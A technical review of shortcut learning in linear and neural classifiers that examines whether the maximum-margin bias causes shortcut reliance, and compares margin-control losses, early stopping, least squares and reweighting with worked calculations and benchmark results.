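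With a well-chosen stopping time, gradient descent provably brings the logistic loss on new data toward the lowest possible value as the training set grows. Without stopping, the loss goes to infinity, because the classifier keeps assigning higher probabilities to its wrong predictions. Early stopping can also reduce the error rate. For one class of problems, any classifier that fits all n training labels has an error rate above the minimum by at least a constant divided by √(log n). Such a classifier therefore needs exponentially many examples to get close to the minimum, whereas early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, both the loss and the error rate on new data rose once the classifier began to fit the whole training set.

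These results have little bearing on shortcuts when the stable feature is perfect, because the new data come from the training distribution and no feature in the model acts as a shortcut. The benefit of early stopping also depends on label noise, and Wu and colleagues note that earlier results for data without noise show no such benefit. Their best stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem describes what careful tuning could achieve.

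Stopping training before a classifier memorises the minority through noise does not necessarily make it use the stable feature. In Puli and colleagues' data, with 10 minority examples out of 1,000 and a shortcut of size 10, the shortcut contributes about 98 times as much as the stable feature after the first gradient step. Early stopping also resembles a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. Wu and colleagues prove that, for matching settings, the two methods give weights that differ in direction by at most 45 degrees. In Puli and colleagues' experiment with 800 coordinates, larger penalties of this kind lowered accuracy when the correlation reversed.

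Early stopping is more likely to help when some labels are wrong. In Alavi's simulation, stopping before the classifier fitted the one corrupted example would have avoided the collapse in worst-group accuracy.

CelebA, which contains label errors, may be a similar case. Puli and colleagues got their best model from ordinary training on CelebA at epoch 13. Its loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority, and its worst-group test accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher than that of a run with a lower learning rate. But the two runs also differed in weight decay, and Puli and colleagues attribute the small margins to the combination of a high learning rate and strong weight decay. They also chose the stopping point and the training settings using worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they used average accuracy over the two classes instead, the worst-group accuracy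 of ordinary training fell from 72.8% to 57.5% on CelebA, but only from 70.8% to 69.1% on Waterbirds.

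## The case that fitting the labels is enough

The margin, geometry and training accounts all concern losses that keep decreasing as margins grow. Lim and colleagues instead study linear classifiers trained with the squared loss, which penalises margins above 1. They argue that a shortcut can still dominate under this loss, which would mean that the maximum-margin bias is not necessary for dominance. They attribute the preference for shortcuts to "learning the label itself", but do not deny that maximising the margin is also a cause.

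The argument is that gradient descent learns the patterns of large clusters of examples first, and that these patterns still have more weight when training ends. Only the second claim is relevant to whether the margin account is complete.

### The kernel of a linear classifier

The neural tangent kernel describes how training changes a model's outputs instead of its weights. A gradient step on one example also changes the output on others, and the kernel k(x, x′) measures how strongly a step on x′ changes the output on x. It is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs. For f(x) = w·x, the gradient is x, so k(x, x′) = x·x′. A very wide linear network with several layers has the same kernel, multiplied by the number of layers.

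An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs that training changes in size but not in shape. A function φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ if averaging k(x, x′)φ(x′) over the data x′ gives λφ(x). For the linear kernel and φ(x) = x·v, this average is x·(Hv), where H is the average of x′x′ᵀ over the data. So for φ to be an eigenfunction, v must be an eigenvector of H. If v has length 1, λ is the average of (x·v)², which is large when the inputs extend far in the direction v.

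Under the squared loss, the part of the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−ηλt), so doubling the eigenvalue halves the learning time. The eigenvalue depends only on the inputs, so an eigenfunction can have a large eigenvalue without predicting the label well.

### Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues

Lim and colleagues model the data as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Cluster k contains a share πₖ of the examples, all with the same label, scattered around a centre μₖ with variance σₖ² in every direction. Most of the data is in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. To support this model, they show two-dimensional plots of inputs from Waterbirds and from a set of coloured digits, in which the inputs group by shortcut. Such plots support the clustering, but not the assumption of equal variance in every direction.

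Let s = Σ πₖσₖ² be the average variance within clusters. Then

H = sI + Σ πₖμₖμₖᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Proposition 3.1 follows directly. The eigenvectors are those of the second term, and the variance adds s to every eigenvalue. If the centres are perpendicular and have length 1, each centre is itself an eigenvector, with eigenvalue s + πₖ. Gradient descent therefore learns the direction of a larger cluster faster.

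### The weights after training

Proposition 3.2 gives the weights that minimise the expected squared loss. For perpendicular centres, the weight on the direction of cluster k is, apart from the sign of its label,

wₖ = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²).

The formula describes the best linear fit to the whole distribution, so it does not require the network to be wide or the kernel to stay constant during training.

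Suppose each label has one cluster with a share of 0.45 and one with a share of 0.05, and all four centres are perpendicular and of length 1:

| Variance within clusters | Ratio of learning speeds | Weights (large, small cluster) | Ratio of weights | Accuracy (large, small cluster) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1, 1 | 1 | 100%, 100% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.82, 0.33 | 2.5 | 98%, 80% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.31, 0.05 | 6.5 | 76%, 54% |

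When the clusters have no variance, the classifier fits all four centres exactly and cluster size has no effect on the final weights. Adding variance gives the larger clusters more weight, although nothing in the loss rewards a large margin.

The two ratios multiply to 9 in every row because wₖ is πₖ divided by the eigenvalue. So the large clusters have the smallest final advantage where their speed advantage is greatest. If training starts from zero, the weights first grow in proportion to the cluster shares, so their ratio starts at 9 in every row and falls towards the value in the table. Longer training reduces the imbalance, as in the training account, but here the imbalance stops shrinking at a level that depends on the variance.

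The proposition assumes that the labels separate the clusters almost completely. The last row fits this assumption poorly, because at variance 1 even two equal-sized clusters with perpendicular centres overlap so much that the best classifier gets 24% of examples wrong.

Some of the imbalance also improves prediction. At variance 0.1, equal weights would classify 94% of every cluster correctly, while the fitted weights classify 96% of the whole dataset correctly. Hermann and colleagues count reliance on a feature as bias only when it exceeds the optimal classifier's, so by their standard not all of the imbalance is bias.

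### Why the variance matters

Variance within clusters acts as a penalty on large weights. If an input is its cluster's centre plus random noise, the noise adds s‖w‖² to the expected squared error, so the total is

Σ πₖ(yₖ − w·μₖ)² + s‖w‖².

This is ridge regression on the cluster centres, meaning least squares with a penalty on the squared norm. Raising a cluster's margin towards 1 requires the same norm whatever the cluster's size, but reduces the error on more examples when the cluster is large. The classifier therefore leaves the small clusters further from their targets.

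So the claim that fitting the labels is enough needs qualifying. The maximum-margin bias is absent, but noise in the inputs still creates a preference for small weights. The margin account also depends on such a preference, though it comes from a different source.

The same kind of penalty explains why Bombari and Mondelli found shortcut reliance in penalised regression but, on average, none without a penalty. Unpenalised least squares returns the true weights, which are zero on the shortcut, plus an error from the label noise that averages to zero. With a ridge penalty, the average weight on the shortcut need not be zero. Their upper bound on this reliance is looser when the shortcut's variance is concentrated in a few directions, which gives its covariance large eigenvalues, and when the stable feature nearly determines the shortcut.

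They tested the first of these effects on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks, with the background as the shortcut. They spread the background's variance more evenly over its directions before fitting, and the model relied on the background less. They also prove that a model with many more random features than examples behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even if nobody adds one.

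Hermann and colleagues had earlier used the kernel to study features that differ in availability, meaning how easily a model can extract them. A larger feature, for example, can be more available. They assumed very small variance and concluded that linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature. Lim and colleagues consider that assumption risky, and the first row of the table shows what it can hide.

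The test behind that conclusion is also narrow. When the two classes are opposite and have almost no variance, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. Rescaling a feature in the test then changes the size of the output but not its pattern, so the test cannot detect a bias. But within that eigenfunction, each feature contributes to the margin in proportion to the square of its size.

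### The illustration in two dimensions

Lim and colleagues illustrate Proposition 3.2 with a small nonlinear network that has two layers and ReLU units. They trained it to classify four clusters in a plane. The cluster centres were all equally far from the origin, and the shortcut clusters were on the horizontal axis. They varied the share of the data in the shortcut clusters and the variance within clusters.

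When the variance was large, changing the clusters' shares tilted the decision boundary, and larger clusters had more influence. When the variance was very small, the boundary stayed where it was. This matches the linear formula. However, when clusters overlap, the best boundary also depends on their shares, so the tilt alone does not show that training favours shortcuts more than good prediction requires. The paper also applies the theory to ResNet-18 and derives from it that a strong enough margin penalty leads to the same boundary as the squared loss.

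### A cluster is not a feature

The horizontal axis in that illustration stands for a shortcut, but in Waterbirds the majority clusters differ in both bird and background. If the bird and background features have equal magnitude, and the bird is the first coordinate, the majority centres are at ±(1, 1) and the minority centres at ±(1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the theory applies, but the majority's direction is "bird plus background" and the minority's is "bird minus background".

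Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on these two directions, each scaled to length 1. The bird's weight is (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and the background's is (w₁ − w₂)/√2. Both w₁ and w₂ are positive, so the bird always has the larger weight. With 90% of images in the majority and variance 1, w₁ is almost four times w₂, but the bird's weight is still larger, at 0.40 compared with 0.24 for the background.

More generally, the formula for perpendicular centres gives every cluster's centre a positive margin. The noise is symmetric, so the classifier is right on more than half of each cluster, including the smallest. But in the setting of Puli and colleagues' theorem, which uses a different meaning of dominance, the classifier is right on at most half of new minority examples.

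The centres stop being perpendicular when the features differ in size. Proposition 3.1 still applies to the four-point dataset when the background has size 2 and 95% of the images are in the majority. The top eigenfunction weights the bird by 0.42 and the background by 0.91, and gradient descent learns it 31 times as fast as the other one. This explains well why training picks up the background first. But the final squared-loss solution is (1, 0), which ignores the background. That solution puts a weight of 0.42 on the top eigenfunction and 0.91 on the slower one, so the weight on the top eigenfunction does not reliably measure shortcut reliance.

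### Speed of learning and final influence

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that when the cluster centres differ in length, a cluster that is learned faster can end up with less influence on the classifier. A longer centre has a larger eigenvalue, but fitting it may take less weight. For example, with a variance of 0.1, a large cluster could have share 0.45 and centre length 0.3, and a small cluster could have share 0.05 and centre length 1. The large cluster's eigenvalue would be slightly smaller (0.14 against 0.15), but its weight would be almost three times as large (0.96 against 0.33).

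This limitation matters less if influence means contribution to the margin instead of weight. For perpendicular centres, the direction of cluster k contributes

wₖ‖μₖ‖ = 1 − s/λₖ

at the cluster's centre, which always rises with the eigenvalue λₖ. In the example, the large cluster's contribution is 0.29 and the small cluster's is 0.33.

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) separates speed from influence more clearly. It also studies a linear classifier with the squared loss on Gaussian clusters, using two clusters of equal size on opposite sides of the origin. The label depends on a direction that is only weakly aligned with the line between the clusters. Cluster membership is a shortcut because it is enough to classify 90% of examples correctly.

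The eigenvalue along the line between the clusters was 161 times as large as in the other directions. The classifier first aligned almost perfectly with that line, but ended up almost perfectly aligned with the true rule. In this data, the variation within clusters carries the information about the label. In the data of Lim and colleagues, every example in a cluster has the same label, so that variation is only noise. A classifier that learns a shortcut quickly may therefore later keep it or abandon it.

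### When the stable feature is perfect

The margin account was meant to explain why a classifier relies on a shortcut when a perfect stable feature is available. In the Gaussian mixture, noise affects every direction, so the stable feature is not perfect. We can see what the squared loss does in both cases by writing it in terms of features instead of clusters.

Let a and c be the average contributions of the stable feature and the shortcut to a majority margin, and let p be the majority's share. Suppose each feature's strength varies independently from example to example. Let R₁ be the standard deviation of the stable feature's strength divided by its average, and let R₂ be the same ratio for the shortcut. The expected squared error is then

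p(1 − a − c)² + (1 − p)(1 − a + c)² + a²R₁² + c²R₂².

The last two terms penalise reliance on a feature whose strength varies. Writing q = 2p − 1 and minimising gives

c/a = qR₁² / (1 − q² + R₂²).

The shortcut dominates when this ratio is above 1, which never happens if both features vary equally. If the stable feature does not vary at all, R₁ = 0 and the shortcut gets no weight, no matter how large it is or how strong the correlation is.

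The data of Puli and colleagues belong to this last case. Their clusters vary only in the noise coordinates, so with enough data the squared loss leads to the stable feature alone. Their theorem on uniform margins gives the same result for any finite sample with more examples than coordinates and at least one example from each group. Fitting the labels is therefore not enough to produce shortcut reliance in the setting where they first observed it.

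Fitting the labels can be enough to make a classifier rely on a shortcut when there are more coordinates than examples. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 examples and 10,000 coordinates, the smallest-norm exact fit relied far more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. Gradient descent on the squared loss reaches this fit when it starts from zero. Because the stable feature predicted the labels perfectly and every margin was exactly 1, a preference for small weights can explain the result, but a preference for large margins cannot.

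When the stable feature varies more than the shortcut, the shortcut can dominate without extra coordinates. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, reached a similar conclusion for a two-layer network trained with the squared loss, during an early phase when the network behaves like a linear model. They treat the stable feature and the shortcut as separate directions, which avoids the problem with clusters. When the minority is very small, the stable feature's contribution by the end of that phase is at most about √2·R₂/R₁, so the shortcut dominates if it is much less noisy than the stable feature.

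The stable feature can vary in strength and still be perfect. One example is the data of Garg and colleagues, with the stable feature's size again between 0.1 and 1. Then R₁² is 0.22 and R₂ is 0. With unlimited data, the squared loss gives:

| Majority share | Stable contribution (average) | Shortcut contribution | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 81% |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 47% |
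| 99% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0% |

A linear classifier that used only the stable feature would make no errors, but its margins would vary by a factor of ten. The squared loss penalises both large and small margins. Moving weight to the shortcut makes the majority's margins more equal but worsens the fit on the few minority examples.

On the same data, by contrast, the maximum-margin classifier's weight on the shortcut goes to zero as the sample grows. This is stronger evidence than the Gaussian mixture that the maximum-margin bias is not necessary, because the shortcut dominates in the other classifier even though the stable feature predicts the labels perfectly.

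## Does limiting the margin remove the shortcut?

If a preference for large margins causes shortcut reliance, a loss that stops margins from growing should reduce it. Puli and colleagues designed several such losses, and networks trained with them did better on their worst-performing groups. Lim and colleagues reply that a strong enough limit on the margins turns logistic regression into least squares, which can also favour the shortcut. Each side is right about some datasets, and a small example shows how the two kinds of dataset differ.

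### Four losses that stop margins from growing

A margin-control loss falls as an example's margin grows to some value and rises beyond it. Write ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) for the logistic loss. Puli and colleagues use four versions:

- **σ-damp** shrinks the margin before applying the logistic loss: ℓ(m·(1 − σ(m/T))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and T sets the scale. The shrinking factor falls towards zero as the margin grows.
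- **σ-stitch** is the logistic loss up to a margin of u. Beyond u it is ℓ(2u − m), the mirror image of the same curve.
- **marg-log** adds a penalty of λ log(1 + f(x)²) to the logistic loss.
- **Spectral decoupling** adds a penalty of λ f(x)². It comes from *Gradient Starvation*, which derived it for a different reason.

The losses differ a lot in how hard they push against a very large margin. For T = 1, u = 1 and λ = 0.1:

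| Loss | Margin with the lowest loss | Loss there | Loss at a margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | none | – | 0.00005 |
| σ-damp | 1.28 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| σ-stitch | 1 | 0.31 | 8.0 |
| marg-log | 2.65 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Spectral decoupling | 1.18 | 0.41 | 10.0 |

(For σ-damp, the main text of the paper gives the best margin as 0.278T. That is the largest value that ever enters the logistic loss, and the margin that produces it is 1.278T.)

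The squared loss also fits the definition because it is lowest at a margin of 1. The results on least squares therefore apply to one kind of margin control.

These losses can reduce shortcut reliance because the shortcut makes margins unequal. If the stable feature contributes a and the shortcut contributes c, majority margins are a + c and minority margins are a − c, apart from noise. Once the majority is past the best margin, its gradient lowers both a and c. The minority is still below the best margin, so its gradient raises a and lowers c. The groups have opposing effects on a, but both reduce c.

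### What they do on linear data

Puli and colleagues tested all four losses in their experiment with 1,000 examples and 300 coordinates. Ordinary training stayed below 50% test accuracy even after 100,000 epochs. With margin control, the classifier reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy within 5,000 epochs.

Their theorem on uniform margins explains why these runs end at a classifier that uses only the stable feature. Let m\* be the margin with the lowest loss. A classifier that gives the stable feature a weight of m\* and ignores all other features has the lowest possible loss on every example. When there are fewer coordinates than examples, the theorem implies that no other linear classifier achieves this. The spectral decoupling and σ-stitch losses are also convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum.

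However, this run is weaker evidence about the maximum-margin bias than it looks, because limiting the margin mostly fixed slow convergence. The maximum-margin classifier for data of this size also depends almost entirely on the stable feature, but ordinary training was still very far from reaching it. Under spectral decoupling, the loss has its minimum at finite weights, and the penalty keeps the loss curved all the way there. With a suitable step size, the remaining error therefore shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, whereas with the logistic loss alone, the error in the direction shrinks at a rate of only about 1/log t.

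The two losses converge to different classifiers when the minority has 10 examples instead of about 100. The shortcut then dominates the maximum-margin classifier, while the classifier that minimizes a margin-control loss still uses only the stable feature. This comparison directly supports the margin account, because only the loss has changed.

### Two explanations of spectral decoupling

*Gradient Starvation* introduced the output penalty to stop one feature from slowing the learning of another. It tracks a number αᵢ for each example, which at the end of training equals 1/(1 + e^m), the size of the logistic loss's slope on that example. With an ordinary penalty on the weights, the change in αᵢ depends on the values for all the other examples whose features overlap with its own. If a penalty of (λ/2)f(x)² replaces the weight penalty, the overlaps cancel and αᵢ changes at a rate proportional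 to

log((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) − αᵢ/λ.

No other example appears in this expression, which is why the method is called "decoupling".

The expression is also the same for every example, so every αᵢ settles at the same value and every example ends with the same margin. The decoupling and uniform-margin explanations therefore lead to the same result. But the cancellation works only if the model can set the output on each training example independently. A linear classifier with 300 coordinates and 1,000 examples cannot do this, which is another reason the original derivation does not cover that run.

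When a linear classifier has more coordinates than examples, the cancellation does work, but uniform margins no longer rule out the shortcut. Gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest-norm weights that give every example the margin m\*. These weights point in the same direction as the least-squares solution, whatever the penalty's strength. In the earlier calculation with 10,000 coordinates, that solution relied mostly on the shortcut, so it would get almost every new minority example wrong even though all its training margins are equal.

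Limiting the output also does not limit the distance between the boundary and the data. In the two-dimensional example in *Gradient Starvation*, a network trained with the output penalty used both coordinates, and its boundary lay farther from the training points than the unpenalised network's. Weight decay had no such effect in that example. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that weight penalties can suppress useful features along with shortcuts.

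### Results on images and text

Puli and colleagues tested the losses on three standard datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut) and CivilComments (whether an online comment is toxic, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut). They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the images and BERT, a language model, on the comments.

The experiments compared margin control with ordinary training and with two methods that train two models in sequence. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) uses its first model to estimate each example's shortcut feature, then trains the second to produce similar representations for examples that have the same label but different shortcut features.

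Each cell in the table gives two worst-group accuracies, in percent. The first comes from choosing the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. The second comes from choosing them by average accuracy over the classes, so it doesn't require group labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
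| CNC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

Every margin-control loss beat ordinary training on every dataset, by 5 to 10 points when group labels were available for selection. Without those labels, the gain was 13 to 19 points on CelebA and 5 to 10 on the other two datasets. Margin control took no longer per epoch than ordinary training, while the two-stage methods took two to nine times as long.

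Each figure is the average of only two runs. For ordinary training on CelebA with group labels, the standard deviation was 9.4 points, so the two runs must have differed by at least 13 points. The better of the two was probably about as good as a typical run with margin control. The CelebA results without group labels are more convincing, because the gains there are much larger than the variation between runs.

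The two-stage baselines look too weak on the image datasets. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) lists JTT's worst-group accuracy as 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, which are 15 and 6 points higher than in the rerun by Puli and colleagues. On CivilComments the two figures are almost the same. Puli and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between their CNC result on Waterbirds and the published one to the unusually large weight decay that the method's inventors chose for its first stage. They used the same weight decay in both stages to keep the amount of tuning similar across methods. That is reasonable, but it means the table doesn't show margin control beating these methods at their best.

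The results without group labels are harder to dismiss. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that even methods that do not train on group labels need them to choose the final model, and its own comparison selects every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy. In *SAGE* (2026), JTT falls from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA when the validation data has no group labels. Margin control lost 4 to 11 points there and at most 4 on the other two datasets.

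Puli and colleagues also report that margin control was less sensitive than ordinary training to the learning rate and weight decay. On CelebA, ordinary training exceeded 60% worst-group accuracy with only two of eight combinations, while every margin-control loss stayed above 70% with all eight. However, for each combination they used group labels to tune the margin-control losses' own settings, which ordinary training doesn't have.

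They suggest that combining a large learning rate with strong weight decay helps ordinary training because it keeps margins small. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, confirm that large learning rates reduce shortcut reliance on many datasets, but they emphasise the role of confident mistakes on minority examples during training. Such mistakes have large negative margins, so their explanation is not simply that all margins stay small.

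### The gap that remains

On the image datasets, methods that train on group labels do considerably better than margin control. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group. The best margin-control results are 11 and 6 points lower. The comparison is not fair because group DRO has more information, but it shows that much of the remaining error on these two datasets is avoidable.

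Wrong labels explain some of the worst-group error on CelebA. When Puli and colleagues made all four groups equal in size, which removes the shortcut's correlation with the label, σ-damp reached a worst-group accuracy of 89%, and many of the remaining errors were on mislabelled images. With the correlation present, the same loss reached 79.4%. The difference of about 10 points is a rough estimate of how much the shortcut still lowers worst-group accuracy under margin control.

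The benchmark versions of the losses limit margins and also correct for class imbalance. In all three datasets, one class makes up more than three-quarters of the examples, and a single limit could lead a network to fit the common class and neglect the rare one. Puli and colleagues therefore gave each class its own settings. For spectral decoupling, the penalty became λ(f(x) − γ)², with a separate target γ for each class, which they tuned on validation data. Some of the improvement may come from this correction rather than from limiting the margin. A comparison with ordinary training that used a similar correction would have helped to separate the two effects.

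### An independent test

Lim and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on Waterbirds and CelebA with a pretrained ResNet-18. They concluded that shortcut learning occurred under the logistic loss, the squared loss and spectral decoupling.

The measure uses a "shortcut label" for each of the four groups, which is the label the trained network gave to most of that group's test images. On Waterbirds, this label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water, so it differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land. On CelebA, it differs only for blond men.

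They then compared the network's predictions with both labels. On Waterbirds, the predictions matched the shortcut label on about 83% of test images and the true label on about 82%, whichever loss they used. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. Since the two labels differ in only one group, these comparisons show only that the network got more than half of that group wrong. Spectral decoupling therefore did not bring accuracy on this worst group above 50%. It could still have raised that accuracy by several points with little effect on the averages, because the group is a small part of the test set.

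This result is much worse than the 80.5% that Puli and colleagues reported on Waterbirds, but the setups differ. Lim and colleagues used a smaller network, a different optimiser and a fixed penalty strength of 0.1, and they describe the penalty without separate targets for the two classes. The groups that failed, waterbirds on land and blond men, both belong to the rarer class, and the separate targets were meant to prevent this failure. The test therefore shows that an untuned output penalty can fail, but it doesn't contradict the benchmark results.

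### From an output penalty to least squares

Lim and colleagues show in Corollary 3.3 that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes infinitely strong, the weights of a linear classifier take the same direction as under the squared loss.

To derive it, write the penalty as (λ/2)f(x)², let H be the average of xxᵀ over the data, and let b be the average of yx. We assume that H is invertible. At the minimum of the squared loss, the gradient is zero, which gives

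Hw = b.

At the minimum of the penalised logistic loss, the same condition is

λHw = average of yx / (1 + e^m).

A larger λ makes the weights smaller. As λ goes to infinity, every margin goes to zero, so 1/(1 + e^m) goes to ½. The right-hand side becomes b/2, and the weights approach H⁻¹b/(2λ), which is the least-squares solution multiplied by 1/(2λ). The outputs shrink towards zero, but predictions depend only on their signs.

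The penalty does not have to be very large for the approximation to be good. For small margins, 1/(1 + e^m) is approximately ½ − m/4. The average of m·yx is Hw, so including the −m/4 term gives (λ + ¼)Hw = b/2, which leaves the direction of w unchanged. The first term that can change the direction is m³/48. At λ = 1, a typical margin is about 0.4, so this term is about 0.001, while 1/(1 + e^m) is about 0.4. This fits an illustration in the paper, in which a small ReLU network trained with λ = 1 to separate four clusters in a plane had a boundary that matched the one from the squared loss.

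If the original loss is the squared loss, the penalty only changes Hw = b to (1 + λ)Hw = b, so w has the same direction for every λ. The version with class targets leads to least squares more directly, since its penalty λ(f(x) − γ)² is itself a squared loss.

### Two theorems about different data

The corollary shows that strong margin control leads to the least-squares solution. Whether that solution still relies on the shortcut depends on the data.

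When the data of Puli and colleagues has fewer coordinates than examples, least squares uses only the stable feature, so the corollary describes a good outcome in that case. The corollary was intended for data in which examples vary within each cluster.

We can move from one case to the other by letting the stable feature vary. Suppose its strength has an average of 1 and a variance of s², independently of the shortcut, while the shortcut's strength is constant. Let p be the majority's share and q = 2p − 1. With unlimited data, the average contributions under least squares are

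stable: (1 − q²) / (1 − q² + s²), shortcut: qs² / (1 − q² + s²).

With 90% of examples in the majority, q is 0.8:

| Variance s² | Stable contribution | Shortcut contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The first row is the data of Puli and colleagues. As the variance grows, the shortcut takes over.

A defender of margin control could object that if the variation is normally distributed noise, the stable feature sometimes has the wrong sign, so the shortcut adds real information. Alavi shows that this alone can make the shortcut dominate. If features err independently, the best logistic classifier makes each one contribute the log-odds that it is right. A stable feature that is right 90% of the time then contributes 2.2, while a shortcut that is right 95% of the time contributes 2.9. The shortcut therefore dominates at finite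 weights, without any maximum-margin bias. A test of the margin account needs a stable feature that varies but is never wrong.

### A perfect stable feature of varying strength

The earlier example with a stable feature of size 0.1 to 1 met this condition but covered only the squared loss. The calculation below is this report's own and also covers spectral decoupling. The stable feature is the label times 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, so it is perfect because its sign always gives the label. The shortcut is 1 or −1, and there are no noise coordinates. The variance s² is 0.25.

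The maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut zero weight. Weak examples in both the majority and the minority need a margin of at least 1, so 0.5w₁ + w₂ and 0.5w₁ − w₂ must both be at least 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both constraints is (2, 0). This result holds only if the training set contains at least one weak minority example. Without one, the maximum-margin weights would be (1, 0.5) because of geometric skew.

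The table compares this classifier with least squares and with spectral decoupling, using a penalty of 0.1 f(x)², the strength that Puli and colleagues used:

| Majority share | Method | Stable contribution (average) | Shortcut contribution | Margin on weak minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Least squares | 0.59 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| 90% | Spectral decoupling | 0.71 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 95% | Least squares | 0.43 | 0.51 | −0.30 |
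| 95% | Spectral decoupling | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.31 |
| Either | Maximum margin | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With 90% of examples in the majority, both margin-control methods narrowly misclassify the weak minority examples, which are half of the minority. With half the penalty, spectral decoupling would classify them correctly, but only barely. The stable feature still contributes more than the shortcut on average, so the shortcut causes errors without dominating. When the majority is 95% of examples, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut dominates under both methods, and the errors no longer depend on the exact strength of the penalty.

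As in the earlier example, this happens because the stable feature alone gives unequal margins, and minimizing these losses evens out the margins by moving some weight to the shortcut.

Ordinary training does better than margin control on this data, and it does so within a finite training time. With the exponential loss, infinitely small steps and weights that start at zero, gradient descent also misclassifies the weak minority examples at first. It classifies them correctly from about t = 11 onward when the majority's share is 90%, and from about t = 36 onward when it is 95%.

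### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The last example confirms that shortcut dominance does not require a preference for large margins, even when the stable feature is perfect and there are no spare coordinates for memorising. Lim and colleagues' conclusion is correct, but to prove it, their corollary needs an example of data on which least squares favours the shortcut over the stable feature, and their simplest case does not provide one.

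The same example shows that the preference is not sufficient either, since the maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight. Puli and colleagues proved that maximising the margin does make the shortcut dominate when the minority is small, there are enough noise coordinates and the shortcut is large enough. On such data, if there are still fewer coordinates than examples, replacing the logistic loss with a margin-control loss removes the shortcut completely, which is strong evidence that the bias is a cause there.

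Real image data meets neither side's assumptions. Some birds are easier to recognise than others, so the stable feature varies in strength. A ResNet-50 also has far more weights than Waterbirds has images, so more than one classifier can give uniform margins. Theory therefore does not predict whether margin control helps on Waterbirds. The observed gains of 5 to 10 points could come from smaller margins, faster convergence or the separate treatment of the two classes.

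## Do changes of loss, example weights or optimiser have the predicted effects?

If the maximum-margin bias causes shortcut reliance, a change to training should reduce that reliance if it changes the classifier that training approaches, and otherwise have no effect. Margin-control losses change that classifier, with mixed results. Changing the example weights, the tail of the loss or the optimiser provides further tests. All of these tests are imperfect, because in practice training stops before it reaches the limit, and a change that doesn't affect the limit can still affect the path towards it.

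### Weighting the minority

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a positive constant, usually chosen so that the majority and the minority count equally. With the exponential loss, a constant q turns e^(−m) into q·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log q)), which subtracts log q from the margin. This shift stays fixed while the margins grow, so it eventually stops mattering. The hard-margin problem has one constraint per example, and none of the constraints involves q. On separable data, reweighted and ordinary logistic regression therefore approach the same classifier. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the same holds with a penalty on the squared norm that shrinks to zero.

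Reweighting the examples does change the path gradient descent takes. On the four-point dataset, the shortcut's contribution levels off at ½ log(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the majority's share of the total example weight. When the two groups have equal total weight, this is zero, and the classifier's weight on the shortcut stays at zero throughout training. Reweighting therefore removes statistical skew but not geometric skew.

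*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) examines whether example weights alter convergence to the maximum margin. According to Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar's *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), the 2021 paper found that with common losses the weights do not change the learned model but can speed up convergence on imbalanced data.

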